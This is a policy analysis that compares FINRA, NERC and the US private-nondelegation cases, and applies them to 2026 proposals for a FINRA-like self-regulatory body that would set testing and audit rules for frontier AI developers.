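A new body might not need to earn trust for decades before receiving legal support. In August 1968 City firms were openly questioning the Panel's authority, but eight months later the Stock Exchange and the Board of Trade were backing it. Its reputation grew while it used their sanctions. An AI panel could begin similarly, with a few rules on testing and incident reporting that suppliers had a legal duty to support. It could take on harder judgements about safety once developers had seen how it handled the simple ones.

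## Compulsory membership of a self-regulatory body: FINRA and NERC

American stockbrokers and power companies began with private rules that a company could ignore. Congress later made each industry's rules binding on every company in it and gave a federal agency power over the private body that writes them. Stockbrokers must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Power companies do not have to join the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), but they must follow its standards.

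### A discount that only members could get

In the 1930s the stock exchanges disciplined their own members, but no private body policed the thousands of other dealers who traded "over the counter", directly with customers and each other. In the Maloney Act, the U.S. Congress (1938) invited these dealers to form an association, register it with the SEC and write its rules, but joining was optional. William Douglas, who chaired the SEC, wrote that the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled" and hope never to use it.

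The Act also gave dealers a strong commercial reason to join. An association could forbid its members to trade with a non-member on better terms than they gave the general public. Suppose members sold a share to each other for $20 and to the public for $20.50. A non-member would have to pay $20.50, so it could not match the members' public price and make a profit. Dealers who agreed privately on such a rule would have risked an antitrust case like the one against the dress designers' guild, but the Maloney Act overrode any conflicting law.

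In return, the association had to admit any dealer without a serious disciplinary record, give members a fair say in its affairs and charge them fair dues. It could not fix prices or commissions. Anyone it punished or turned away could appeal to the SEC, which could also strike out its rules, remove its officers or cancel its registration.

Dealers founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) under the Act in 1939, and volunteers ran its fourteen districts. A history by the SEC Historical Society describes the members' discount as "government-sanctioned cartelization", but the SEC limited NASD's power. In 1942 NASD adopted a minimum capital rule to exclude less reputable firms, and the SEC disallowed it because the Act required an association open to the whole industry. In 1945 the SEC ruled that NASD could not enforce agreements on minimum prices.

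By 1962, about 4,750 of the country's 5,785 registered broker-dealers belonged to NASD. The discount had brought in most of the industry over two decades, but about a thousand firms had still not joined.

### Why Congress ended the outside option

In 1963 a large SEC study of the securities markets reported that nobody was examining the firms that had not joined NASD. The SEC proposed making them join. Congress instead told the SEC to supervise them itself, to the same standard that NASD applied to its members. Objectors to the SEC's proposal included brokers owned by insurance companies. These brokers sold mutual funds and feared that Wall Street firms would dominate NASD.

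In 1966 the SEC began examining brokers that had not joined the industry's self-regulatory body, under a programme called SECO ("SEC Only"). It had to duplicate that body's work, including its qualifying exams. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE)*, the programme was expensive and left few examiners for other firms. When brokers' record-keeping collapsed under heavy trading in the late 1960s, the SEC's New York office had ten examiners to cover 2,000 member firms and review 1,700 SECO reports.

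In March 1983 the SEC's chairman, John Shad (1983), asked Congress to close the programme. Only 12% of eligible firms were using it. Shad told senators that it took staff away from more important work to duplicate NASD's, and that treating both groups equally would cost still more. The insurers no longer needed protection because most had joined NASD. Shad also argued that an industry body can enforce ethical standards, such as fair dealing with customers, in areas where a government agency cannot operate as well.

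Congress agreed that June, and about 600 firms moved to NASD (SEC 1984). NASD waived their joining fees and most of their entrance exams. The firms had already been paying similar charges and following similar rules, so the move added little burden.

Shad's argument about duplication is convincing, since the SEC was running a second regulator for an eighth of the industry. But the option to stay outside NASD had given firms an alternative if NASD treated them badly, and Shad did not count its loss as a drawback. After 1983, only the SEC's supervision protected a firm from mistreatment by a body it had not chosen to join.

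Under the U.S. Code, the SEC's registration of a new broker-dealer takes effect only once the firm has joined a registered association, unless the firm trades only on an exchange where it is a member or the SEC exempts it. FINRA, formed in 2007 when NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange, is the only registered association. Some fast-trading firms stayed out of FINRA for years under an old exemption while trading hundreds of billions of dollars a month, according to CCH, a legal publisher. The SEC narrowed that exemption in 2023.

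### Voluntary grid rules and the 2003 blackout

Electricity companies founded NERC in 1968, after a 1965 blackout left about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada without power. A high-voltage grid joins many companies' equipment, so one company's mistake can cut off another company's customers. NERC wrote standards for running the grid safely, but it could not fine a company that broke them.

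On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without its operators realising. Over the next hour and a half, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees it had let grow too tall. Other lines then took on too much power and shut down. Within minutes the failure spread across eight states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. NS Energy's *USA . BLACKOUTS* put the damage at between $4 billion and $10 billion.

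The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) identified at least seven violations of NERC's voluntary standards, most of them by FirstEnergy. The company did not return its system to a safe state within the required thirty minutes after losing the first line. It also failed to warn its neighbours, use its monitoring tools properly or train its operators well enough. The investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron in time. Doing so would mainly have benefited people whom FirstEnergy did not serve.

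The investigators' first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) reported that they also found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts. The industry had therefore known about the problems without fixing them. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) reached a similar view, blaming the organisations responsible for trimming trees.

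NERC had already been asking Congress for mandatory standards. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) choose one private organisation to write and enforce them. FERC chose NERC in July 2006. In March 2007 it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had proposed, according to FMLink's *FERC approves 83 NERC reliability standards* (2007), and told NERC to improve 56 of those 83. The 83 standards took effect on 18 June 2007, almost four years after the blackout.

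Under FERC's regulations (FERC, 2007), the law covers all "users, owners and operators" of the main grid outside Alaska and Hawaii, including city-owned utilities and cooperatives, which FERC does not normally regulate. In practice NERC registers only companies whose equipment is large enough to affect the grid, so a household with solar panels on its roof has no duties.

### How the two bodies work

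| | FINRA | NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Almost every broker-dealer, more than 3,000 firms | Companies that run or use the main grid, above certain sizes |
| Who writes the rules | Staff draft them and the board approves them | Industry experts draft them, companies vote and the board adopts them |
| What the agency can do | The SEC approves, rejects or rewrites rules | FERC approves standards, returns them or orders NERC to write one |
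| Who inspects | FINRA's staff | Six regional bodies under NERC |
| Heaviest sanction | Expulsion from the industry | Fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation |
| Who pays | Member firms | Electricity suppliers, and through them their customers |
| Board | A majority of public members | Trustees independent of the industry |

A firm that wants to become a broker applies to FINRA, which checks its finances, its managers' records and its plans for supervising staff. FINRA has 180 days to decide, and the firm can appeal to the SEC. Once admitted, it can expect an inspection at least every four years, or every year if FINRA considers it risky. The SEC can inspect the same firm again to check for anything FINRA missed.

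If the inspectors find a serious breach, FINRA's enforcement staff bring a case before a hearing panel. The panel can fine the firm, suspend it, order it to repay customers or expel it. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Several firms have challenged this system on constitutional grounds.

In electricity, a regional body investigates and proposes a penalty, and NERC reviews it. The penalty cannot take effect until 31 days after NERC files it with FERC, and FERC can reduce it, raise it or cancel it. The company can ask FERC for a hearing and then go to court. FERC can also investigate and fine companies itself. FERC and NERC do not normally shut down a company that breaks the standards, since that might cause a blackout.

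FINRA is funded mainly by fees from the firms it regulates. It expects operating revenue of $1,623.4 million in 2026, according to its *Financial Reports and Policies*. It aims to break even, and its board approved $150 million in rebates to members for 2025, a year of heavy trading (FINRA annual report, 2026). Its fines came to $74.2 million that year. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* (2026), it can spend fine money only on certain approved purposes. This gives FINRA less reason to fine firms just to balance its budget.

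NERC's money comes from charges that FERC approves each year and that rise with the amount of electricity a supplier's customers use. A utility cannot reduce its bill by threatening to leave. The blackout investigators had asked for funding that would make NERC independent of the companies it oversees, and these charges come closer to that than voluntary dues did.

### Who can rewrite the rules

FINRA's board approves a new rule and then files it with the SEC. In June 2026, for example, it approved a proposal to let firms keep inspecting some of their offices remotely (FINRA, *Report on June Meeting*, 2026). The SEC publishes such proposals for comment and must normally decide within 45 days of publication, but can take up to 240. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them.

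The SEC can also change a self-regulatory body's rules without its consent. In 1938 Congress gave it this power over dealers' associations, but only for matters such as how they chose officers and disciplined members. Congress widened the power in 1975. Some exchanges barred their members from dealing in listed shares anywhere else, which protected the exchanges from competition. In 1980 the SEC used the power to let members deal elsewhere in newly listed shares. Any rule change the SEC makes this way must serve the purposes of the securities laws, and in 1990 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule on shareholders' voting rights because it did not.

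FERC cannot write reliability standards. If it disapproves of one that NERC proposes, it must send the standard back with reasons. It can also order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, and must give weight to NERC's technical expertise when judging the result. The law is arranged this way because a badly drafted technical rule could destabilise the grid, and FERC's staff know less about the grid than the engineers who run it.

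In 2014 FERC used its power to order a standard and got one quickly. The year before, gunmen had fired on an electricity substation near San Jose, California, and knocked out 17 transformers. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical attacks. NERC filed one in May, and FERC approved it in November.

Mandatory standards for cold weather took much longer. In February 2011 a freeze shut down power plants in Texas and neighbouring states, and FERC and NERC investigators recommended better protection against cold. NERC responded with voluntary guidelines. In February 2021 a worse freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, and more than 200 people died. The first mandatory standards took effect in April 2023.

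An agency with the SEC's power could have imposed a standard sooner, though it might have written a worse one. FERC could have ordered a standard after 2011 but did not, which weakens the case for blaming the delay on the limits of its power. The ballot is the greater risk in electricity, because a new standard normally needs a two-thirds vote and most of the voters are companies that would have to follow it. The vote is weighted so that no one type of company dominates. NERC's board can override a failed ballot when FERC has ordered a standard. It first did so in 2024, for rules on how solar and wind plants must behave during disturbances.

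### What the records show

Brokers' disciplinary records are public, so researchers can see what happened to brokers after firms or regulators caught them in misconduct. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used FINRA's database to follow the about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Their definition of misconduct included regulatory sanctions, criminal convictions and settlements of customer complaints.

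Seven per cent of advisers had such a record, and the share was above 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of advisers with a record were repeat offenders. In an earlier version of the paper, Egan and colleagues calculated that advisers with a record were five times as likely to offend as the average adviser.

Firms dismissed about half of the advisers after misconduct, but 44% of those dismissed had a new job in the industry within a year, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. The firms that hired them tended to have more misconduct already, and misconduct was more common where customers were older or less educated. Anyone could look up the records for free, but the customers who most needed them probably did not know they existed.

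These figures show that FINRA often leaves repeat offenders in the industry. They do not show whether a government regulator would do better, because SECO closed in 1983 and the study had no comparable group of brokers under direct SEC supervision. Firms may also have settled some weak complaints to avoid legal costs.

GAO's *Securities Regulation* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the SEC re-examined brokers that self-regulatory bodies had just examined and discovered hundreds of violations those bodies had missed. It also noted that the SEC rarely used the sanctions Congress had given it against the self-regulatory bodies and preferred to negotiate. These findings support supervising such bodies closely, but they also suggest that the supervisor may be reluctant to punish them.

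The absence of another North American blackout on the scale of 2003 is only weak evidence that the mandatory electricity standards work. There were two such blackouts in the 38 years from 1965 to 2003, an average of one every 19 years. At that rate, the chance of having none in the 19 years since the standards became mandatory would be more than a third, even if the standards had no effect. Companies have also installed better monitoring equipment, and some might have trimmed their trees after 2003 without a law.

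Penalties since 2007 have been far larger than anything NERC could impose before, when it could impose none:

| Event | Company | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout in Florida, February 2008 | Florida Power & Light | $25 million |
| Blackout in southern California and Arizona, September 2011 | Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility | $12 million |
| The same blackout | Western Electricity Coordinating Council | $16 million |
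| 127 cybersecurity violations, 2019 | Duke Energy, according to press reports | $10 million |

The Western Electricity Coordinating Council was one of the regional bodies that enforced NERC's standards, and it also ran a control centre responsible for monitoring the whole western grid. Investigators found that the centre had not monitored enough of the grid to prevent the 2011 blackout, which affected 2.7 million customers. FERC uncovered this failure because it could investigate the council as well as the utilities. The council later moved the control centre into a separate company.

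### Leniency and the industry's share of the board

NASD's most serious failure came in the 1990s. Dealers on Nasdaq, the market NASD owned, avoided quoting many share prices in odd eighths of a dollar, so the gap between their buying and selling prices seldom fell below 25 cents, when competition might have cut it to 12.5. Customers paid the difference, which was $125 on 1,000 shares. In August 1996 the SEC found that NASD had not enforced its rules properly and that the dealers had too much influence over it. NASD accepted 14 undertakings, including one to give people from outside the industry a large share of its board seats. It also promised to spend $100 million more on supervision over five years.

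FINRA's board currently has 12 seats for public members, 10 for the industry and one for its chief executive, according to FINRA. On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse this majority. Under the plan, as described in Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), industry members would outnumber public members by one or two, governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six, and the audit committee would keep its public majority.

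FINRA argues that it no longer has the conflict of interest behind the 1996 case, because NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006. It adds that professional staff, not board members, decide whom to prosecute, and that industry governors bring expertise. The first point is true, but dealers did not need to own a market to benefit from lax enforcement. FINRA's members would still choose the budget and priorities of the body that inspects them, and the SEC would have to detect any effect of those choices from outside. The SEC has not yet decided.

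Critics can also point to the falling number of disciplinary cases. It fell by 22% in 2025, from 552 to 431, after a decade of decline, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The total alone does not show whether firms are behaving better, FINRA is settling more problems informally, or FINRA is looking less hard for violations.

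Defenders reply that government regulators miss misconduct too. Bernard Madoff had chaired Nasdaq while NASD owned it, and NASD's examiners missed the huge fraud that he ran until 2008. The SEC's examiners also missed it, although the agency had received detailed complaints about him since 1992. The SEC's failures suggest that abolishing FINRA would not remove the problem, but they also make it less certain that the SEC will notice when FINRA fails.

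### Secrecy and small firms

FINRA performs a public function, but it is not covered by the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request documents from federal agencies, and its board meets in private. NERC is more secretive about some penalties. When it published the $10 million cybersecurity case, it left out the company's name, and reporters identified Duke Energy. Since 2020 NERC and FERC have published nothing about individual cybersecurity violations. They argue that the details would show attackers where a grid is weak. That is a good reason to hide an unrepaired fault, but a weaker reason to hide a company's name years after the repair. Customers and legislators cannot judge from the public record whether these penalties are too low.

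Firms also complain that they cannot see how FINRA reaches its decisions. In 2026 FINRA commissioned an outside review of its enforcement programme. Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* reported in July that FINRA seemed open to the recommendations, under which firms would learn more about a case and have more chances to defend themselves.

About nine in ten of FINRA's members are small firms, with no more than 150 registered staff. The minimum annual fee is only $1,200 (Barnes, 2026, *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike*), but every firm also needs written procedures, a compliance officer and regular checks on its staff. These fixed costs burden the smallest firms most. Membership has fallen from about 5,000 firms when FINRA began to a little over 3,000. Mergers, cheap online trading and technology costs account for some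 of the decline, so the rules are probably only part of the reason. Investment Executive's *U.S. brokers post strong growth* reports that the number of individual brokers has grown by 5% since 2021, to 639,723 in 2025, and that large firms account for most of the latest increase.

FINRA reserves some board seats for small firms, which elect their own governors. *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg* (Randall, 2026) covers the latest election. Small firms can also object when the SEC publishes a proposed rule. Defenders of compulsory membership point out that a government regulator would require much the same procedures of small firms and would charge for its work, as SECO did.

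A firm that objects to FINRA's rules can still escape them in one way, by changing its business. American law treats people who advise on investments for a fee, without trading for commission, as investment advisers. The SEC and the states supervise them directly, and they have no self-regulatory body to join. Many firms have given up their broker's registration and now work only as investment advisers. FINRA's rules no longer apply to these firms, though their customers may see little difference.

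## Constitutional limits on private rules with public force in the United States

Some brokers have sued to escape FINRA, arguing that the US Constitution does not let a private body use the government's power against them. The argument dates from the 1930s, when Congress twice let companies write rules for their competitors and the Supreme Court struck down both laws. Congress would face this constitutional limit if it tried to bind frontier developers to a code that other developers wrote, though the British Parliament faced no such limit when it backed the Takeover Panel.

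### The codes of 1933

In 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and companies were cutting wages and prices to survive. President Franklin Roosevelt's administration thought this competition was making the Depression worse. The National Industrial Recovery Act, which Roosevelt signed that June, let trade associations limit competition by writing "codes of fair competition". A code could set minimum wages, maximum hours and sometimes prices, and companies that followed it were exempt from antitrust law.

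An association drafted a code and submitted it to the President. He had to find that the association was "truly representative" of its industry and open to new members on fair terms, and that the code would not promote monopoly or oppress small companies. He could demand changes. Once he approved the code, it bound every company in the industry, including those outside the association. A violation was a crime, with a fine of up to $500 for each day it continued.

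In less than two years the government approved more than 550 basic codes and about 200 supplementary ones, for industries from steel to burlesque theatres. In 1934 a review board led by the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported that large companies had dominated many of the codes and used them against small companies.

The code for live poultry in and around New York reached the Supreme Court in *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935). Prosecutors had charged the Schechter brothers, who ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, with selling an unfit chicken and letting butchers pick individual birds from a coop, among other things. The code required customers to take the birds as they came. The justices unanimously threw out the convictions.

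In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down the system of industry codes created by the National Industrial Recovery Act. It held that Congress had unconstitutionally handed over its power to make law, because the Act gave the President almost no guidance on which codes to approve. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that Congress plainly could not let trade associations enact laws for their own industries, and that the President's approval did not cure the problem. The Court also held that the Schechters' local sales were outside Congress's power over interstate commerce.

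The commerce ruling would not help an AI developer today, because the Court has read Congress's commerce power far more broadly since 1937. The guidance requirement is also easier to meet now. Congress has to supply an "intelligible principle", and the Court has accepted principles as loose as setting "fair and equitable" prices. A law that told an agency to reduce the risk of mass casualties from frontier models would very probably meet that standard.

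### Coal companies and their smaller rivals

A few months after *Schechter*, Congress passed a law for the coal industry that gave private companies even more power. If the producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum hours with unions representing more than half of the miners, the agreement bound the other producers too. Wage agreements worked in a similar way within each district, and no official had to approve either kind of agreement. Joining the scheme was formally optional, but every company paid a 15% tax on its sales, and only those that joined got nine tenths of it back.

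In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court held that a law giving private people power over others in the same business violated smaller producers' right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the government takes someone's liberty or property. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), a briefing for legislators, the justices objected that the people given this power often had interests opposed to those of others in the business.

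The size of the majority made no difference, even though two thirds of production is more than the 60% that Dutch ministers usually require before they extend a wage agreement. In the earlier example of five developers, the three largest together hold 75% of the computing power, and an American law that automatically bound the other two to an agreement among those three would fail in the same way.

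### Schemes that survived

Farm rules of the same period fared better in court. Under a 1937 law that still governs much of the milk, fruit and nut trade, the Secretary of Agriculture holds a hearing and issues a "marketing order", which can set minimum milk prices or quality standards for fruit. The order normally takes effect only if two thirds of the farmers who vote, by number or by volume, approve it. It binds the dealers who buy from the farmers, even if most dealers refuse to sign.

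The Supreme Court upheld a milk order for the New York area in *United States v. Rock Royal Co-operative* (1939). An official had set the order's terms, and farmers could block it in a vote. The Court reasoned that Congress could have imposed the order without anyone's approval, so it could also make the order depend on a vote.

Congress also rewrote the coal law so that boards of producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or modify them. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards "function[ed] subordinately" to the commission. Under what lawyers now call the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may propose rules for its industry, but a public authority must decide whether they become law.

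In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court considered how closely a public authority must review a private body's work. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for people who would otherwise lack it. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's costs and the industry's revenue, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set each company's contribution. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. The Court answered that it was enough that the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

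That seems to allow an agency to approve an industry code with little review. But the justices also said that the non-profit was "just doing arithmetic" and made no policy. A safety code requires choices about how much risk is acceptable, so a court could decide that the agency has to examine it more closely. The coal boards are a better comparison because proposing a price is also a policy choice. The commission in that case had real power to change what they proposed.

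### Who may punish a horse trainer

The sharpest current dispute is over the regulation of horse racing. In 2020 Congress authorised a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the FTC's supervision. Four of its nine board members come from the industry. Congress copied much of the scheme from FINRA's but did not at first let the FTC rewrite the Authority's rules, as the SEC can rewrite FINRA's. The FTC could reject a rule only if it was inconsistent with the law. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's view.

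In 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act put the private body that writes horse racing's safety rules above the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that oversees it. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules, and the courts that have since considered the amended rulemaking provisions have accepted them.

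Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body, can enforce horseracing rules. The Authority can investigate a trainer, search a barn, impose a fine and sue in federal court. One veterinarian got a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban for leaving two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Duncan (2026) held for the Fifth Circuit that the Authority's enforcement powers belong to the executive branch and that the FTC does not control them. The agency can overturn a penalty afterwards, but the penalty may already have taken effect, and many people settle before any official sees the case. Duncan compares the scheme to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers and has the police review the fines later.

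The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, upheld the same provisions in December 2025. The challengers had attacked the whole law in advance, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) defend that ruling for the US government with the example of a jockey who whips a horse too often. The Authority watches a video of the race and proposes a penalty, and the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself. In December 2025, the FTC also approved a rule that requires the Authority to get its permission before issuing a subpoena or going to court. The Sixth Circuit accepts this kind of solution, but Duncan argues that an agency cannot use a rule to change the division of powers that Congress chose.

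The government's whipping example is fair, but few cases seem to get that kind of review. According to SCOTUSblog, Texas told the Supreme Court in 2024 that the Authority had made more than 2,000 enforcement decisions on racetrack safety and over 375 on drugs, while a judge at the FTC had reviewed sanctions in 13 cases. That is about one in 180. Many of the other cases may have been minor or undisputed, but this supports Duncan's view of who enforces the law in practice.

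Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to step in, and the government wants it to take the Fifth Circuit case. The justices had not decided whether to do so by 8 September 2026, when the Congressional Research Service published its briefing.

FINRA has already lost part of a similar argument. It accused Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, of misusing customers' money and charging some of them $5,000 a month for an account. A FINRA panel ordered the firm's expulsion. While Alpine appealed, FINRA alleged that the firm was still breaking the rules and began a fast-track case to expel it immediately, and Alpine sued.

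In November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that Alpine would probably win its argument that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court reasoned that an expelled broker would probably go out of business before the SEC ruled. It let FINRA continue its case against Alpine, though one of the three judges would have stopped that as well. The ruling was preliminary and did not cover ordinary fines.

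Duncan expressed no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional. He did point out that the SEC has more control over FINRA than the FTC has over the Authority, because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove its directors or end its role.

### Who controls the supervisor

If a public authority must decide, it matters who controls that authority. Until 2026 the President could dismiss a member of the FTC only for a reason such as neglect of duty. On 29 June, the Supreme Court struck down that protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled a 1935 precedent (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The majority reasoned that officials who exercise the President's power must answer to the President. On the same day, the Court ruled on narrow grounds that the administration had not given a Federal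 Reserve official a proper chance to contest her dismissal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

If an agency rejected an industry's AI code, a president who disagreed could now replace the officials who made that decision. This makes it harder to see the agency as a neutral check on the largest companies, especially when the President has praised "self-policing" and signed up those same companies to an accord. But voters would know that the President was responsible for the outcome.

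The ruling may also make private bodies more attractive to legislators who want experts to be independent of the White House, because the President cannot directly dismiss a private corporation's directors. But this independence is what worries the Fifth Circuit, so Congress cannot count on keeping it.

Existing agencies also face some uncertainty. Somin (2026) asks whether *Trump v. Slaughter* can be used to challenge the continued legality of agencies that Congress meant to be independent, if that independence is unconstitutional. A new AI law could avoid the question by stating that the agency's powers survive even if a court strikes down the terms on which its members serve.

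### Objections to a FINRA for AI

Several prominent people have proposed a body like FINRA for frontier AI developers. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas law school. Frazier takes seriously the case for giving private experts substantial authority, which is that the government knows less about AI than the laboratories do, that its procedures are slow or arbitrary, and that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than one that the US government runs alone. But he calls the argument incomplete, because audited self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may not fully acknowledge.

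An agency's lack of expertise is the best reason for it to delegate rule-writing to private bodies, but also the main difficulty in doing so lawfully. After *Consumers' Research*, an agency may be able to delegate lawfully by approving a proposed testing standard it cannot understand, but it can do little to correct a bad one.

Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates against government regulation, thinks that a FINRA-like regulator for AI would be unconstitutional, as FINRA itself is, and that the idea cannot be fixed (*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, 2026). His objection rests on the Appointments Clause, which requires people who hold significant federal power to be officers appointed by the President, a court or a department head. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law, but none of them were appointed this way. The essay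 proposes no alternative design.

The argument's weak point is that the clause covers government officers, and courts have generally treated FINRA as private. The Fifth Circuit rejected the same objection to the horseracing Authority because the government had neither created it nor appointed its directors. If the Supreme Court agreed with Morgan, the ruling would disrupt the whole brokerage industry, which may make the justices cautious.

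The two objections pull in opposite directions, however. More government control helps a private body under the nondelegation doctrine, but too much could turn it into a government body whose leaders need proper appointments. The court decisions suggest a set of features that would deal with most of the risk:

| Feature of the law | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The agency can reject or rewrite any rule because it disagrees with the policy | The horseracing law before its amendment |
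| The agency must approve subpoenas and lawsuits in advance, and the statute itself says so | The Fifth Circuit's view that an agency rule cannot supply this control |
| Penalties wait until the agency has reviewed them or the time to appeal has passed | The Alpine expulsion |
| The agency can investigate and punish developers itself | The FTC's dependence on the Authority to enforce the law |
| The agency can remove the body's directors for misconduct or withdraw its recognition | The contrast with the SEC's power over FINRA |

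Congress could also make the body public. One model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors. The SEC appoints its members, and fees on companies and brokers fund it. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rules protecting its members from dismissal but let the board keep working. An AI board like this could still hire specialists outside the normal civil service pay scale, and Morgan's objection would mostly disappear. But the board would lack the independence from the White House that a private body might have.

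A state that set up such a body would not have to satisfy the federal separation of powers, but due process applies to states too, and some state constitutions are strict. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a cotton growers' foundation that charged other growers for a programme to eradicate the boll weevil, a cotton pest.

### A code by three laboratories, enforced on a fourth

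Suppose Congress creates a private AI safety corporation under the Commerce Department. Laboratories A, B and C write its first code, which requires four weeks of testing by one of five named evaluators before any frontier model goes on sale. The department publishes the draft and receives comments, and the Secretary of Commerce signs the code without reading it. Laboratory D, which had no part in writing the code, releases a model after one week of testing. The corporation fines D $40 million, payable at once, and bars it from releasing anything else for a year.

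D would first argue that its competitors have made law for it, as the large coal producers did. It would probably lose, because the code could not take effect without the secretary's signature. D would have a stronger case if the statute required the secretary to sign any code consistent with the law, since the Fifth Circuit rejected that arrangement for horseracing. D could also argue that the four-week rule, unlike the telephone figures, is a policy choice and so needs a real decision by the secretary. The Supreme Court has not settled that point.

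D's better argument comes from ordinary administrative law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can set aside an arbitrary decision, and an agency has to explain its reasons and answer serious objections. If D had commented that none of the five evaluators could test its kind of model, and the department never replied, a judge would probably send the code back to the department. But judges rarely let litigants question an official about how carefully the official read a file. If the department's staff had written a competent answer to D's comment, the code would probably stand even though the secretary never opened it.

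The penalties are easier to challenge. In the Fifth Circuit, D could argue that a private body may not investigate and fine it without the department's prior approval. The Sixth Circuit would consider whether the department could fully review this fine. Under the Alpine ruling, the one-year ban resembles an expulsion, because a developer that cannot release a model for a year may lose its customers before the department decides the appeal. Most frontier laboratories are in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. That court upheld the SEC's arrangement with FINRA's predecessor in 1982, but according to Duncan, it considered only the power to make rules.

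D would also have a strong due process claim if employees of A, B and C sat on the panel that banned its models. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court agreed that a board of independent optometrists could not fairly decide whether rival optometrists who worked for a chain should lose their licences. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim in the horseracing case because the challengers had not shown that the directors had a financial interest in regulating their competitors.

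D would therefore have a good chance of avoiding the fine and the ban, but a much smaller chance of escaping the code. Most of the constitutional objections would disappear if the Commerce Department investigated the release and imposed its own fine. That might take months, and D's undertested model would stay on sale in the meantime, so the statute would need to let the department order an emergency halt while it decides.

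## Proposals for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI

Between April and July 2026, a law student, Google, the head of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury secretary each backed a body like FINRA for frontier developers, with industry expertise and federal supervision. By early December, the administration had not created one and was relying on the voluntary White House accord.

### Four proposals in four months

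In April, Mark Thomas, then at Harvard Law School, proposed that Congress create a supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds, such as computing power or revenue, to join the Frontier Model Forum. Every major laboratory except xAI already belonged to the Forum voluntarily. Each member would pay fees and have a seat on the board, and the Forum would write binding rules. If a model scored too high on a test of biological risk, for example, its developer would have to run further tests before release. The Forum could fine a developer that skipped them and suspend its model.

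Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published in June, proposes a version called a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. At first, each developer would publish its own framework and hire a professional auditor to check once a year that the developer had followed it. Before releasing a significantly new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. The auditor's report would go to the FARO confidentially, after the company had a chance to fix any problems. Common tests would come later. Until then, a company with a vague framework would pass easily, which is also the weakness of the Seoul commitments. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, called the audits "voluntary", although FINRA and the other bodies that Google cites as models write binding rules.

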